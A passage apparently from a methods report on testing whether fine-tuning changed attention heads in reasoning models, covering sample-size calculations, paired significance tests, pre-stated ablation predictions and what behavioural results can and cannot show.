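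n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With p₁ = 0.300 and p₂ = 0.266, n is 7.84 × 0.405/0.00116, or about 2,750 problems for each condition, compared with the 30 that AIME produces each year.

This formula assumes that each condition has its own problems. Head-removal experiments normally run the intact and the damaged model on the same ones, which helps a great deal if the analysis makes use of it. Most of the variation in a score comes from some problems being easier than others, and that variation affects both runs equally. What remains are the problems whose outcome changed. Let b be the share that removal breaks and c the share it fixes. The number of problems needed is then

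n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If removal breaks 5.0% of the problems and fixes 1.6%, the net fall is again 3.4 points, but 440 problems are enough to detect it. More problems are needed if the model's answers vary a lot between attempts. If removal breaks 11.7% and fixes 8.3%, the net fall is the same, but detecting it takes about 1,350 problems. Running the intact model twice shows how many outcomes change by chance alone.

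The matching significance test, McNemar's test, treats each problem whose result changed as a coin toss. In Syed's study, a combination of the two edits did better than the Astra edit alone on 135 problems and worse on 54. If the combination and the Astra edit were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a billion. On a 30-problem test, an edit that breaks five problems and fixes none gives p = 0.06, and it would have to break six to get below 0.05. The AIME model answered only nine problems correctly, so an edit could break at most nine.

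Running several attempts at each problem reduces sampling noise, and Kundu ran four per MATH-500 problem. Repeated attempts do not make up for having too few problems, because a set of 30 may still happen to suit one model.

### Predictions fixed in advance

Researchers use behavioural tests to establish what the model gained, and they remove heads to establish which parts it needs. They can connect the two results by using a head's proposed role to predict which problems the model should fail without it.

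Suppose the claim is that fine-tuning taught a head to fetch the result of one step for use in a later one. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Write two sets of problems that contain the same number of calculations and have similar length and wording. In the first, each calculation uses the previous result. In the second, the calculations are independent and the model reports them all.
2. Adjust the sets until the intact model scores about the same on both, well away from 0% and 100%.
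3. Write down the predicted loss on each set, and the result that would count against the claim.
4. Remove the head, and separately remove matched controls.
5. Do the same in the base model.

If the claim is true, removing the head from the fine-tuned model should greatly reduce accuracy on the chained problems and have little effect on the independent ones. Removing a head that retrieves numbers from the text would reduce accuracy on both sets, as would removing one of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found. If the head's role is new, removing it from the base model should have little effect on either set, provided the base model can solve enough of the problems for a drop to show.

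Suppose removal lowers accuracy from 60% to 45% on the chained problems and from 61% to 59% on the independent ones. The evidence for the claim is the difference between the two losses, 13 points. This difference combines the noise from both sets, so detecting it takes about twice as many problems per set as detecting a single loss of the same size.

The predictions can also cover the kinds of errors the model makes. If the head fetches intermediate results, the damaged model should often choose the right operation but apply it to a wrong number. This prediction is less likely to come true by accident than a prediction that accuracy will fall.

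Writing the predictions down first matters because a researcher who has seen which problems fail can nearly always find something they have in common. Kundu's replication is a good example, although it is about weight edits rather than attention heads. Before the main language-model experiment, Kundu recorded that the MIT result would count as replicated if the edit made with 50 practice batches raised the MATH-500 score by at least 20 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Kundu set a separate rule for the Gemma control and logged every later change of procedure with a date and a reason.

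### Four possible outcomes

The claims of a before-and-after study should depend on whether attention changed more than it does between reruns of the same training, and on whether the gain generalises to altered and new problems, tested with equal length limits and suitable formats.

| Attention changed | Gain generalises | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model improved beyond its training problems, and its attention changed too. Whether the heads caused the gain, and whether the ability is new, are still open. |
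| Yes | No | Training altered attention, and the higher score belongs to particular problems or formats. The results do not support learned reasoning, however sensible the attention maps look. |
| No | Yes | The model improved. The cause may be in the MLPs, in the value and output weights, or in an attention change too small to detect. The results do not support a claim about where heads attend. |
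| No | No | Training raised one score. The results support neither claim, though they do not show that the model is unchanged inside. |

Even the first outcome can occur without new reasoning. The MIT edit altered only MLP weights, but heads in later layers take the altered stream as input, so their attention very probably changed too. The gain also carried over to GSM8K and to IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the score rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Endless repetition lowers the score on any benchmark, so the real cause, a reduction in repetition, became clear only when the edited model was compared with the base model's other mode. In Kundu's replication, raising the sampling temperature alone, which makes token choice more random, accounted for nearly all of the IFEval gain.

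### What answers alone cannot reveal

One objection to all these tests is that a model's answers don't show how it arrived at them. The two weight edits, for example, worked differently but gave similar results. Astra reversed a direction in the middle of the network. Claude rescaled the final layer, which has the same effect as a higher temperature, and made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to close its thinking block. With 50 practice batches, the edited models scored 67.1% and 68.2% on GSM8K, and both hit the token limit on about a third of the MATH-500 answers.

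Detailed behavioural results often distinguish mechanisms that a single score does not. For example, accuracy at several length limits clearly distinguished Astra's edit from Syed's. The answer of 1/12 to the altered seating problem is more informative than a score of "incorrect", because it is the answer to the original problem. Behavioural tests are also enough for some claims. They can show whether a model solves new problems that its base model cannot, which a complete map of its heads would not show.

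Behavioural tests are weaker evidence of whether a model follows a general procedure or has many shortcuts, since enough shortcuts can pass any finite test. Internal evidence can help because researchers can use a proposed mechanism to predict results on untested problems. If a head that fetches intermediate results attends to them reliably over ten steps but not over fifteen, a researcher can predict that accuracy will drop at fifteen steps and then test it. If accuracy does drop, the researcher has reason to trust the account of the mechanism beyond the problems already tested. If accuracy stays high, the model is using something else, and the head is not the explanation.
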